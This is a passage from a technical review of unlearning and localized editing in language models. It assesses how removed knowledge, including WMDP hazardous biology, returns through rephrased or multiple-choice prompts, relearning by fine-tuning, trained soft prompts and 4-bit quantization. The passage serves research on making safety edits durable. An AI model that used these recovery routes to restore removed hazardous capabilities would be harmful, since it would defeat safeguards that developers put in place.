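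Even for pruning, a good circuit score did not guarantee a good result. Pruning by EAP-IG's ranking preserved only 57.1% of the accuracy. Across ten ranking methods, those whose circuits were more faithful under patching tended to be worse at choosing what to prune (a correlation of −0.78). These results cover only one model and one task, but they are another reason to test an edit directly instead of relying on the faithfulness of its circuit.

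### Planting knowledge in known weights

The strongest evidence for targeting comes from Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*. Like Lee and colleagues, they put knowledge in a known place in the model, but they also tested whether it came back after unlearning.

They started with two OLMo models, of 1 and 7 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model. Text about a group updated only that group's weights, while ordinary text updated all the weights. The people to forget came from three of the groups, and the people to remember came from the other three.

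The researchers knew which weights held the details, so they could score how well an unlearning method finds those weights. The score is the chance that a random weight from the forget groups' share changes more, or in a more relevant way, than a random weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each method, they used whichever definition of "change" gave the best score.

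None of the three existing methods did much better than chance at targeting the correct weights. The best, SimNPO (a variant of NPO), scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model. Yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as an oracle method that could change only the correct weights. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, an edit could produce the desired outputs without changing the correct weights.

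Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on personal details of other people and queried them about 100 people from the forget set, making 200 attempts per person. In both models, the oracle leaked email addresses for the fewest people. SimNPO leaked them for more, and the two other methods, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, leaked them for many. But SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle for phone and driving-licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

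This suggests that the location matters more for durability than for the model's immediate output, which makes sense if edits elsewhere only cancel the knowledge without removing it. But the experiment has no random control. The oracle differs from SimNPO in having the right location, in its training loss, and in changing about 15% of the eligible weights instead of all of them. Training a random 15% with the oracle's loss would have separated these effects. Lee and colleagues had the random control but didn't try to bring the knowledge back, so neither study shows whether choosing the right weights makes removal last.

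Ordinary models may also have no equivalent of these planted weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that a model's memories may not be confined to a small region. If so, even a perfect localisation method would find no small region to edit.

### Choosing better parts to train

These results may be due to researchers targeting the wrong stage of the mechanism. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests editing the MLPs that look up a fact rather than the later parts that extract it for the answer, because the model could still extract a fact that remains in it some other way.

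Another reply is to aim at the circuit that will exist after training. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict it without a full training run:

1. Train a copy of the model very lightly, on 1% of the data for one pass at 1% of the usual learning rate.
2. Estimate each part's effect on the task before and after this trial, using gradients as EAP does.
3. Extend the trend to estimate each part's effect after full training, then select the parts with the largest predicted effects.

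The prediction in step 3 is

future effect ≈ current effect + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + K·Δθ)] · K·Δθ

Here Δθ is how far the trial moved the weights θ, K is how many times further full training might move them, and S is the rate at which the part's effect changes as the weights change. The formula averages S at the start and the end. Nobody knows K in advance, so the method averages the predictions for ten random values of K.

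Suppose the trial lowers part A's effect from 0.50 to 0.49 and raises part B's from 0.10 to 0.12. If these trends continue for 20 times the distance, A's effect will be 0.30 and B's will be 0.50. A mask based on the current model would give priority to A, while one based on the predicted circuit would give priority to B.

The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B in two ways. In one, they trained only the top 20% of individual weights. In the other, they used LoRA and gave larger adapters to the more important components. These are the accuracies on Boolean logic and arithmetic. (The paper also covers language understanding, but it gives results ten points apart for the same method in different tables.)

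| Basis for choosing parts | Weights: logic | Weights: arithmetic | LoRA: logic | LoRA: arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Current model | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| Model after the trial | 92.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Predicted model | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The choice of weights made a large difference here. On arithmetic, the predicted weights beat random weights by 55 points, while weights chosen from the current model beat random weights by only 12. Most of the gain came from the trial itself, though extending the trend helped more on harder arithmetic problems.

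Training all the weights on arithmetic scored very low, which suggests that the training settings didn't suit it, so the comparison with random selection is more informative. That comparison makes it hard to argue that it never matters which weights are trained. A mask can help a lot if it contains the parts that the training will use.

It is still unknown whether this helps with removal, because all of these tasks involved learning a skill. Fixing the mask in advance may also be unnecessary. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) keeps the unlearning objective fixed and examines which weights it should update and whether that choice should change later. Choosing the weights that training would use most readily is also risky for removal, because they may be the weights that can most easily suppress an answer rather than the ones that contain the knowledge.

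## Does the behaviour return under new prompts or further training?

The behaviour often returns. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues trained selected parts of language models to forget which athletes play basketball. When an automated discovery method chose the weights to train, the edited model never gave the right sport in the training format, but it still picked "basketball" 77% of the time in multiple-choice questions. When the researchers instead trained MLPs they had identified by hand, the figure was 11%.

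### Tests for what remains

A low score on the training prompts shows only that the model no longer answers those prompts correctly. The simplest further test is to ask for the same fact in another way. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, used RMU to remove 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, from Gemma-2-2B. The edited model correctly answered 7.3% of open-ended questions about the removed concept, but 43.4% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get 25% right. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simply rephrasing the question, or putting five examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold.

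Another test uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. If the probe can tell from them which sport an athlete plays, the information is still there, even if the model's answers don't show it. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found about as much knowledge of Harry Potter in the activations of an early model meant to have forgotten it as in those of the original model. But probes can miss information that is stored in the weights and not active on the prompt. For example, they find little of the removed knowledge in models edited with RMU, although some prompts still draw it out.

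The relearning test looks for such hidden information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the removed facts into two sets, retrained the edited model on one and scored it on the other. (They retrained on four fifths of the facts, while Guo and colleagues used half.) The facts must be independent, so that learning some doesn't help with the rest. If retraining on 50 people's birth years brings back those of 50 other people, the second set must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger summarise the result as

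recovery rate = edited model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested. For invented birthdays added by fine-tuning, it was below 35% for two of the three. That is close to complete removal, because a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. Benchmarks that add their facts by fine-tuning, such as *TOFU*, may therefore make removal look more durable than it would be for facts from pretraining.

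*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) plausibly suggests that retraining on some facts restores others because the edit relies on one mechanism shared by all of them. Suppose each right answer has a score of 5, and the edit subtracts 6 whenever a question is about an athlete. Retraining on half the athletes might shrink the subtraction to 1, which would also restore the right answers about the other half.

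Passing the test doesn't prove that the information is gone, since an edit could hide each fact separately. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a failure can also be misleading, because some tests add so much new information that they re-teach the model. Different kinds of test can also give different results. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), further training restored what a model had forgotten, but several prompt-based attempts did not.

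### Lookup and extraction

Interpretability researchers had earlier divided factual recall into two stages, lookup and extraction. For the prompt "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of", early MLPs add information about the sport to the vector at the athlete's name during lookup. During extraction, later heads and MLPs move this information to the last token and turn it into the word "basketball". Guo and colleagues expected edits to the lookup stage to last longer, because they would keep the sport out of the residual stream.

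They trained a probe after every layer to locate the lookup stage for sports facts. Probe accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. They left out attention heads, although some heads in later layers also affected how the model represented the sport.

The probe method doesn't work for CounterFact, a dataset of varied facts whose answers don't fall into a few categories. There they patched individual paths through the model:

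1. Patch the direct path from each head and MLP to the output. Those that strongly affect the gap between the right and wrong answers are the extraction components.
2. Patch the path from each MLP to the extraction components. Keep the MLPs that change the gap by more than 0.02 as the lookup components.

The automated methods, causal tracing and attribution patching, skip this intermediate step and score each component by its effect on the final output.

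Whichever parts they selected, the researchers trained them with a loss of the form

L = λ₁ · L(change) + λ₂ · L(retained facts) + λ₃ · L(ordinary text)

In the editing tasks, the first term teaches the model a false answer. In the basketball task, it is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right sport. This term falls from 2.30 to 0.11 as p drops from 0.9 to 0.1, but cutting p further to 0.001 lowers it by only another 0.10. The pressure to lower p therefore fades once the right answer is unlikely, unlike with gradient ascent.

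The sports dataset covers 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. One task was to make the model forget every athlete in one sport, and another was to make it assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes across all three sports. For CounterFact, the researchers replaced the answers to 16 or 64 facts the model recalled well. As controls, they trained the whole model, all the MLPs, random components or random MLPs. The automated, hand-chosen and random selections had the same number of weights.

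### Did hand-chosen layers make the edit last?

These are the results for forgetting basketball players, as percentages. Lower is better for the direct and multiple-choice questions, and higher is better for the other two columns.

| Trained part | Direct question | Retained facts | Multiple choice | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
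| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Both automated localisation methods did far worse on multiple choice than training the whole model. Training only the lookup MLPs did better than training the whole model, but by a much smaller margin. MMLU scores differed by less than two points, which is weak evidence of any difference in general knowledge.

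The random components are a weak control here because training them caused little forgetting, even in the training format. The researchers reused the learning rate from causal tracing instead of tuning one for the random components.

A model could also pass this task by avoiding the word "basketball" while still representing who plays it, because all the forgotten athletes play basketball and none of the retained ones do. The lookup edit scores 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four sports offered, which suggests some avoidance of this kind.

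Assigning wrong sports to selected athletes closes the loophole, because other athletes still play each sport. The lookup edit carried over best to multiple choice, where the model gave the assigned sport over 40 percentage points more often than after any other edit.

On the relearning test, the model recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after the lookup edit. If these figures are plain accuracies, 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, so the model may still have favoured the false answers it had learned. The appendix describes the whole-model edit, the all-MLP edit and both random controls as "competitive" on this test. The relearning results are therefore good evidence against automated localisation, but weak evidence that hand-chosen layers beat random ones.

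Relearning revealed little on the other tasks. When the edit covered every player of a sport, all versions returned to 100%, but half the players are enough to teach the model what to say about the rest. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7%. The lookup edit again did best on multiple choice there and had slightly smaller side effects on similar facts. In a separate experiment that set weights to zero instead of training them, there were no significant differences on paraphrases or similar facts.

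The lookup edit also did better on the probe test. After the automated edits, a probe could still identify the original sport in early layers, with accuracy peaking close to 100%. But this test is partly circular, because the researchers had used probes to choose the layers to edit. Changing those layers should change what a probe finds there, whether or not the edit would last. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all the MLPs or random MLPs did about as well as the lookup edit.

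### Is lookup the reason?

Guo and colleagues argue that automated methods favour the extraction stage because it has the most direct effect on the output. To check this on CounterFact, they counted how many weights a method selected from each stage. They then trained masks that set about 6 million of the weights in each selection to zero, and recorded where those weights were.

| Method | Selected: extraction MLPs | Selected: lookup MLPs | Set to zero: extraction MLPs | Set to zero: lookup MLPs |
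| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 60.0% | 9.1% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Causal tracing | 30.0% | 36.4% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| Lookup MLPs | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.55% |
| All MLPs | 100% | 100% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| Whole model | 100% | 100% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Attribution patching fits the explanation, since it selected most of the extraction MLPs and few of the lookup ones. Causal tracing fits much less well, since it selected a slightly larger share of the lookup MLPs, and its mask removed almost as many weights from them as from the extraction MLPs. The whole-model mask removed even fewer lookup weights, yet unrestricted training was usually at least as robust as causal tracing. Editing the lookup layers therefore can't be enough on its own. Leaving the extraction layers alone may also matter, because an edit that can change the output directly can succeed with less change to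 the stored fact.

Gemma-2-9B is another awkward case. Causal tracing picked out some of its lookup layers, so edits guided by causal tracing should have been harder to undo. But training short sequences of vectors to act as prompts recovered over 60% accuracy on the athletes after automated edits, compared with less than 40% after edits to the lookup layers, all MLPs or the whole model.

A stress test by Deeb and Roger gives more direct support. They fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, so the first half had to store the facts. They then froze the first half instead and unlearned some of the birthdays. Accuracy on those fell from 98% to 35%, but relearning quickly brought it back to 83%. When they used the same method to unlearn fine-tuned birthdays with no layers frozen, the recovery rate was below 35%. The two experiments also used different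 retain sets, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the higher recovery is what one would expect if editing layers after the ones that store a fact only hides it.

The lookup edit may still owe some of its success to how early the edited layers are. For sports, the lookup layers make up most of the early part of the model, and a change there affects everything downstream. The random MLPs come from all depths, so comparing against them doesn't show whether the edit works because it targets lookup or because it targets early layers.

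Durability may also depend on which part of a representation the edit changes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that unlearning mostly altered the dominant directions in a model's activations, and that relearning easily reversed those changes. Changes along minor directions lasted longer, and a method that targeted those directions resisted relearning better. An edit to the right layer could therefore still be easy to reverse.

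### Edits that leave the weights alone

An ablation applied at run time, such as Li and colleagues' 12 cut edges or SHIFT's switched-off features, works only while its software is running. *CRISP* (2025) points out that the underlying knowledge remains intact. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) therefore lists closed weights as a requirement for its run-time method.

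When a company serves the model from its own computers, users can't switch the ablation off. But they can still try new prompts, and an ablation that misses a backup route to the behaviour can fail on those prompts, just as a weight edit can.

A developer who keeps control of the weights can also repeat a permanent edit. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) proposes adding the same weight update again after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute. A developer who publishes the weights cannot do this to other people's copies, so the edit has to survive further training without being reapplied.

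### Relearning after permanent local edits

PISCES, the method introduced in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), makes feature ablation permanent. A sparse autoencoder splits the MLPs' value vectors into features. The researchers select features whose associated words match the concept to be erased, find the value vectors in which those features are strong, set the features to negative values and write the edited vectors back into the model.

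They tested it on 11 concepts. For relearning, they retrained the model on text about the concept, after removing the answers to the test questions from that text. All figures are percentages of the original model's score, and lower is better in the first and last columns. ELM trains a LoRA update, and MEMIT edits individual facts.

| Model | Method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
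| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

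On Llama, PISCES and RMU give almost the same results before relearning, but relearning restores much less of the original performance after PISCES than after RMU. It still restores about half to two thirds of that performance after the PISCES edit. None of the other methods edits an equally large random set of features, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right features and how much from this style of editing.

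MEMIT matched PISCES after relearning on Gemma, but it had cut the MMLU score almost in half, and a badly damaged model may simply be worse at relearning. The same concern applies to SimNPO, which resisted relearning of phone and licence numbers as strongly as the oracle did in the experiment by Boglioni and colleagues. In their 7-billion-parameter model, SimNPO lowered MMLU by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5. However, damage doesn't always prevent relearning. Deeb and Roger still recovered facts after RMU had badly hurt performance on the material the model was meant to retain.

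PISCES edits only MLPs, and some of the knowledge that returns may come from other parts of the model. Suslik and colleagues suspected the token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each word before any layer runs. Their method, EMBER, splits these embeddings into shared directions and subtracts those related to the concept. It changes the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per concept. When they combined it with a similar edit to the MLPs, little of the knowledge returned. Llama's multiple-choice accuracy after relearning was 35%, compared with 70–76% for earlier methods and 25% for guessing.

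EMBER's effect clearly depends on what it subtracts from the embeddings. Used alone, and before any relearning, EMBER lowered Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on the concepts to 45.8%. Replacing the same embeddings with their average left accuracy at 69.6%, and adding noise to them left it at 76.9%. The gain from editing embeddings as well as MLPs also fits the earlier evidence on redundancy.

### Fine-tuning and filtered data

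Full fine-tuning is a weak baseline for durability, because further training often restores what it removed. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used five common unlearning methods to bring a Llama model's accuracy on a forget set to zero, then retrained it on 10% or 30% of that set, and accuracy on the rest recovered substantially. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the unlearning method NPO lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 26%, about the level of guessing, but retraining raised it to 51% and, with more examples, to 63%. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* reports that none of the methods it tested withstood further training, and that even training on Wikipedia text returned models treated with the older methods to their original scores.

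Filtering the training data makes unwanted behaviour much harder to restore than editing the model does, because a model that never saw the material has nothing hidden to recover. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model edited with RMU needed 50 steps of retraining to match one trained on unfiltered data, while a model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining, over ten times more than with the best methods applied after training.

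The gap between RMU and filtering may also widen as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), RMU lost robustness faster than filtering did as model size increased. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model edited with RMU recovered with one-thirteenth as many tokens as a model trained on filtered data. However, *DETER* (2026) more than doubled resistance compared with filtering alone by actively suppressing the material during pretraining.

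RMU changes only MLP weights, so these comparisons already include a restricted edit, although RMU doesn't choose those weights by searching for where the knowledge is stored. The effects of PISCES and EMBER last longer than RMU's, but their relearning tests measure accuracy after a fixed amount of retraining, not the amount needed for full recovery. The results therefore can't show how much of the gap between RMU and filtering these methods close.

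The small size of a circuit edit may make it less durable. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that models tended to resist relearning better when their edited weights were further from the originals. An edit that changes only a few weights slightly stays close to the original. *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (Guo et al., 2024), an earlier version of the lookup experiments, similarly found that automated localisation allowed smaller edits but made them "much less robust". Size can't be the whole explanation, because in a later comparison of masks of equal size, the edits to lookup layers still held up better under multiple-choice questions.

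## Does the removal survive compression of the model?

The removal often doesn't survive compression. Developers commonly compress a language model before release by quantizing it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization can undo much of an edit. On average, models trained to forget certain texts kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

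*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a remedy called MANSU, which edits only a circuit and makes every change large enough to have a good chance of surviving the rounding. Its edits held up at 4 bits, but on the paper's main test, NPO's edits did too. NPO uses no circuit, and it made the model forget almost exactly as much.

### How rounding can undo an edit

Four bits can represent only 16 different values. The simplest scheme spaces these values evenly and rounds each weight to the nearest one:

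Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Here N is the number of bits and Δ is the bin width, the gap between neighbouring values. If the largest weight is 200, Δ is 25 at 4 bits and 1.5625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 10 to 11:

| Precision | Bin width | 10 becomes | 11 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit | 1.5625 | 9.375 | 10.9375 |
| 4-bit | 25 | 0 | 0 |

At 4 bits, the edited weight and the original round to the same value. If this happens throughout the model, the compressed version still has the knowledge that the edit was meant to remove.

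Unlearning usually makes small changes to a model's weights, because developers use low learning rates and a retain term to protect other abilities. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, compared the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model before and after gradient ascent with a retain term. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights were exactly the same. After 4-bit rounding, at least 99.94% of the weights matched those of the original model.

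That last figure explains less than it seems to, because the match was already 99% at 8 bits, and Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization restores hardly anything.

A small change doesn't always vanish. If a weight is close to a boundary, the change pushes it into the next bin, and it jumps by a full bin width. When weights are spread evenly within their bins, a change of one hundredth of a bin width makes about one weight in 100 jump by 100 times the intended amount. The average change stays the same, but the individual changes are much noisier, and wider bins make the noise worse. Whether the forgetting survives depends on how well it tolerates this noise.

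Small changes to the weights may undo the removal. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) moved an edited model's weights in random directions and found that the forget loss changed much more sharply than the retain loss (*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*). The model had forgotten the material only within a small region around its final weights, and rounding can move the weights out of that region.

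### What 4-bit quantization restored

Zhang and colleagues used MUSE, a benchmark for methods that remove either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books from a model. This table gives scores from 0 to 100 for answering questions about the news articles meant to be forgotten. Lower scores mean more forgetting.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
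| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | – | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent, matching original predictions on retain set | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| NPO, matching original predictions on retain set | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |

At 4 bits, all four edited models scored almost as high as the 4-bit original. Two more sophisticated 4-bit schemes, GPTQ and AWQ, gave nearly the same results. Compression also weakened the removal done with RMU, raising the model's score for reproducing Harry Potter word for word from 14.2 to 50.5.

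But the rebound isn't inevitable. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, ran similar full fine-tuning baselines on the same benchmark and saw little or none. For gradient ascent with training on the retain set, the word-for-word Harry Potter score stayed at zero after 4-bit quantization, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiment it rose from 0 to 17.9. The size of the effect probably depends on training settings, such as the strength of the retain term. (Some of the baselines on news articles had also forgotten very little, so they had little to recover.)

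### Larger changes in fewer places

One remedy is to make larger changes to the weights, but doing this to every weight can wreck the model. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold and trains only the attention heads and MLPs with the largest gradients on the forget set. When they added SURE to NPO, the score for reproducing Harry Potter text word for word at 4 bits fell from 66.0 to 0, but the score for retained knowledge also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. When they added it to gradient ascent, a trivia score fell from 6.7 to 0.

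Restricting the training to selected parts of the model clearly helped at this learning rate. In one setting, the retained-knowledge score was 46.5 with the restriction and 1.6 without it. But the experiment didn't include a comparison with randomly chosen parts, so the choice of parts may not matter.

Wang and colleagues also train selected layers, and they simulate rounding during training so that the model learns to forget despite it. On the news articles at 4 bits, their model forgot roughly as much as SURE's and kept slightly more of the knowledge it was meant to retain. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also edits only selected layers, but its forgetting was still generally weaker at 4 bits than at 8.

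An edit can survive compression without targeting a circuit. Abitante and colleagues used LoRA in every linear layer, which allowed a higher learning rate, and some of their edited models barely changed at 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026), whose method alters the model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery at 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression raised the score for knowledge of the removed news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 35.4 scored by a model retrained without them.

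### How MANSU works

MANSU combines a circuit search with a rule about the size of each change:

1. **Locate.** Run EAP-IG on 50 questions from the forget set, comparing prompts that contain the right answer with prompts that contain a wrong one. Add up the scores of the edges entering each MLP and keep the highest-ranked MLPs.
2. **Block.** Train only those MLPs, with gradient ascent on the forget set and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on general-knowledge questions. Skip any weight that matters a lot to the retain set, as measured by its average squared gradient there.
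3. **Enlarge.** After training, find every weight that moved by less than 8.4×10⁻⁴ (the "floor") and move it by exactly that much in the same direction.

In the main description, the method keeps ten MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but the appendices indicate that the reported results use only the top five. In both versions, the "circuit" is just a list of whole MLP layers.

The enlargement step changes the edit drastically. Training lasts at most 30 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the optimiser typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Few weights can therefore move much further than 3×10⁻⁵ before the enlargement, so nearly every changed weight ends up exactly at the floor. The final edit keeps the direction of each change but discards its size. (One appendix instead describes resetting changes below the floor to zero. That would delete almost the entire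 edit, so it is presumably a mistake.)

The version that Sadhu and colleagues tested doesn't guarantee that the removal survives compression, though they describe survival as guaranteed "by construction". They use NF4, a 4-bit format whose bins are narrower near zero. The narrowest bins in these layers are typically about 1.19×10⁻³ wide, and the minimum weight change is 70% of that. A weight at a random position in one of these bins therefore has about a 70% chance of crossing into the next if it moves by the minimum. In the widest bins, the chance is below 25%.

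### The arithmetic of update size

Sadhu and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning can't make changes large enough to survive. Close to the original weights, changing n weights by δ each raises the retain loss by roughly ½ · n · F · δ², where F is the average sensitivity of the retain loss to those weights. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the largest allowed change is

δ = √(2ε / (n · F))

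They set ε to 0.02 and F to 1. For a model with 8.03 billion weights, this gives:

| Share of weights changed | Number of weights | Allowed change per weight | Floor ÷ allowed change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 8.03 billion | 2.2×10⁻⁶ | about 380 |
| 3.2% | 257 million | 1.2×10⁻⁵ | about 67 |
| 0.0007% | 57,000 | 8.4×10⁻⁴ | 1 |

Confining the edit to 3.2% of the weights allows each change to be 5.6 times larger, since 1/√0.032 ≈ 5.6. That is still far too small, which is why MANSU also enlarges the changes. (The 3.2% is the share of weights that end up different. The five MLPs contain about 11% of the model, and spreading the edit over all of that would leave each change about 125 times too small.)

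The formula can't be right with these numbers, though. If 257 million weights each move by 8.4×10⁻⁴ and F is 1, the retain loss should rise by ½ × 257 million × (8.4×10⁻⁴)², or about 91. Even a tenth of that rise would destroy the model, yet the edited model still answers general-knowledge questions, so F must be far below 1 for the weights that MANSU changes. Sadhu and colleagues assumed the value of F instead of measuring it. With a smaller F, other methods could also make changes larger than the limits in the table.

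Their measurements also contradict the idea that rounding erases small changes. Gradient ascent on the whole model moved a typical weight by 1.2×10⁻⁶, about 1/700 of the floor. If rounding had erased those changes, accuracy on hazardous biology questions should have returned to roughly the original 0.763, but it rose only from 0.260 to 0.310, so about 90% of the forgetting survived. This is easier to explain if a small share of the weights shift by a whole bin.

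### Results on hazardous knowledge

The main test uses the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing would score 0.25. The retain split consists of WMDP questions that the model isn't trained to forget.

| Method | Full precision | 4-bit | Change | Retain split | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 0.763 | – | – | 0.763 | 0.603 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 0.260 | 0.310 | +0.050 | 0.260 | 0.235 |
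| Gradient ascent, three MLP layers | 0.547 | 0.573 | +0.027 | 0.560 | 0.483 |
| NPO | 0.443 | 0.423 | −0.020 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| SimNPO | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.295 |
| LUNAR (redirects activations) | 0.621 | 0.638 | +0.017 | 0.619 | 0.571 |
| MANSU | 0.430 | 0.390 | −0.040 | 0.523 | 0.573 |

MANSU removed about 65% of the model's advantage over guessing. It lowered accuracy by 0.333, and NPO lowered it by 0.320. Accuracy didn't recover with either method when the model was compressed to 4 bits. Sadhu and colleagues write that NPO forgets only half as much as MANSU, but the accuracy drops in their own table contradict this.

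MANSU also misses its own target for side effects, a loss of at most two percentage points on the retain set and on general benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 24 points on the retain set and by three on MMLU. The drop on the retain set may not be a real side effect, since those questions are also about hazardous biology.

The number of test questions is unclear. The appendix gives 100, but most of the scores are multiples of 1/300. A few, such as MANSU's 4-bit score of 0.581 on another model, fit neither number. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.430 is 2.9 points with 300 questions and 5.0 points with 100. The gap between MANSU and NPO is 1.3 points, or four questions out of 300, which is too small to show that either method is better.

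The four-point fall at 4 bits corresponds to 12 questions. Both versions of the model answered the same questions, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. If more than about 37 did, a net change of 12 could easily be chance.

Sadhu and colleagues interpret the fall as quantization amplifying the erasure. But quantization also lowers the accuracy of unedited models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the original model's score on the news articles dropped by 9.5 points. Sadhu and colleagues don't report how the original Llama does at 4 bits, so the four-point fall may just be ordinary damage from compression.

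The comparison with NPO looks different on other subjects and on a second model, Qwen-3-8B. Each pair gives NPO's result and then MANSU's.

| Model and subject | Original accuracy | Full precision | 4-bit | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, chemistry | 0.533 | 0.253 / 0.333 | 0.227 / 0.307 | 0.538 / 0.584 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 0.477 | 0.340 / 0.323 | 0.343 / 0.313 | 0.568 / 0.586 |
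| Qwen, biology | 0.803 | 0.283 / 0.617 | 0.320 / 0.581 | 0.492 / 0.729 |
| Qwen, chemistry | 0.560 | 0.237 / 0.307 | 0.237 / 0.274 | 0.515 / 0.714 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 0.537 | 0.360 / 0.497 | 0.393 / 0.464 | 0.715 / 0.721 |

At 4 bits, NPO left less of the hazardous knowledge than MANSU in four of these five cases, even where some of what NPO had removed came back. MANSU preserved MMLU scores better, especially on Qwen. But on Qwen it also removed much less of the hazardous knowledge, cutting the model's above-chance accuracy in biology by only a third.

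MANSU looks stronger on smaller models. On Llama-3.2-3B, it lowered biology accuracy from 0.687 to 0.434, while NPO lowered it only to 0.648. The status of these results is uncertain, because another appendix describes MANSU's results on smaller models as available on request.

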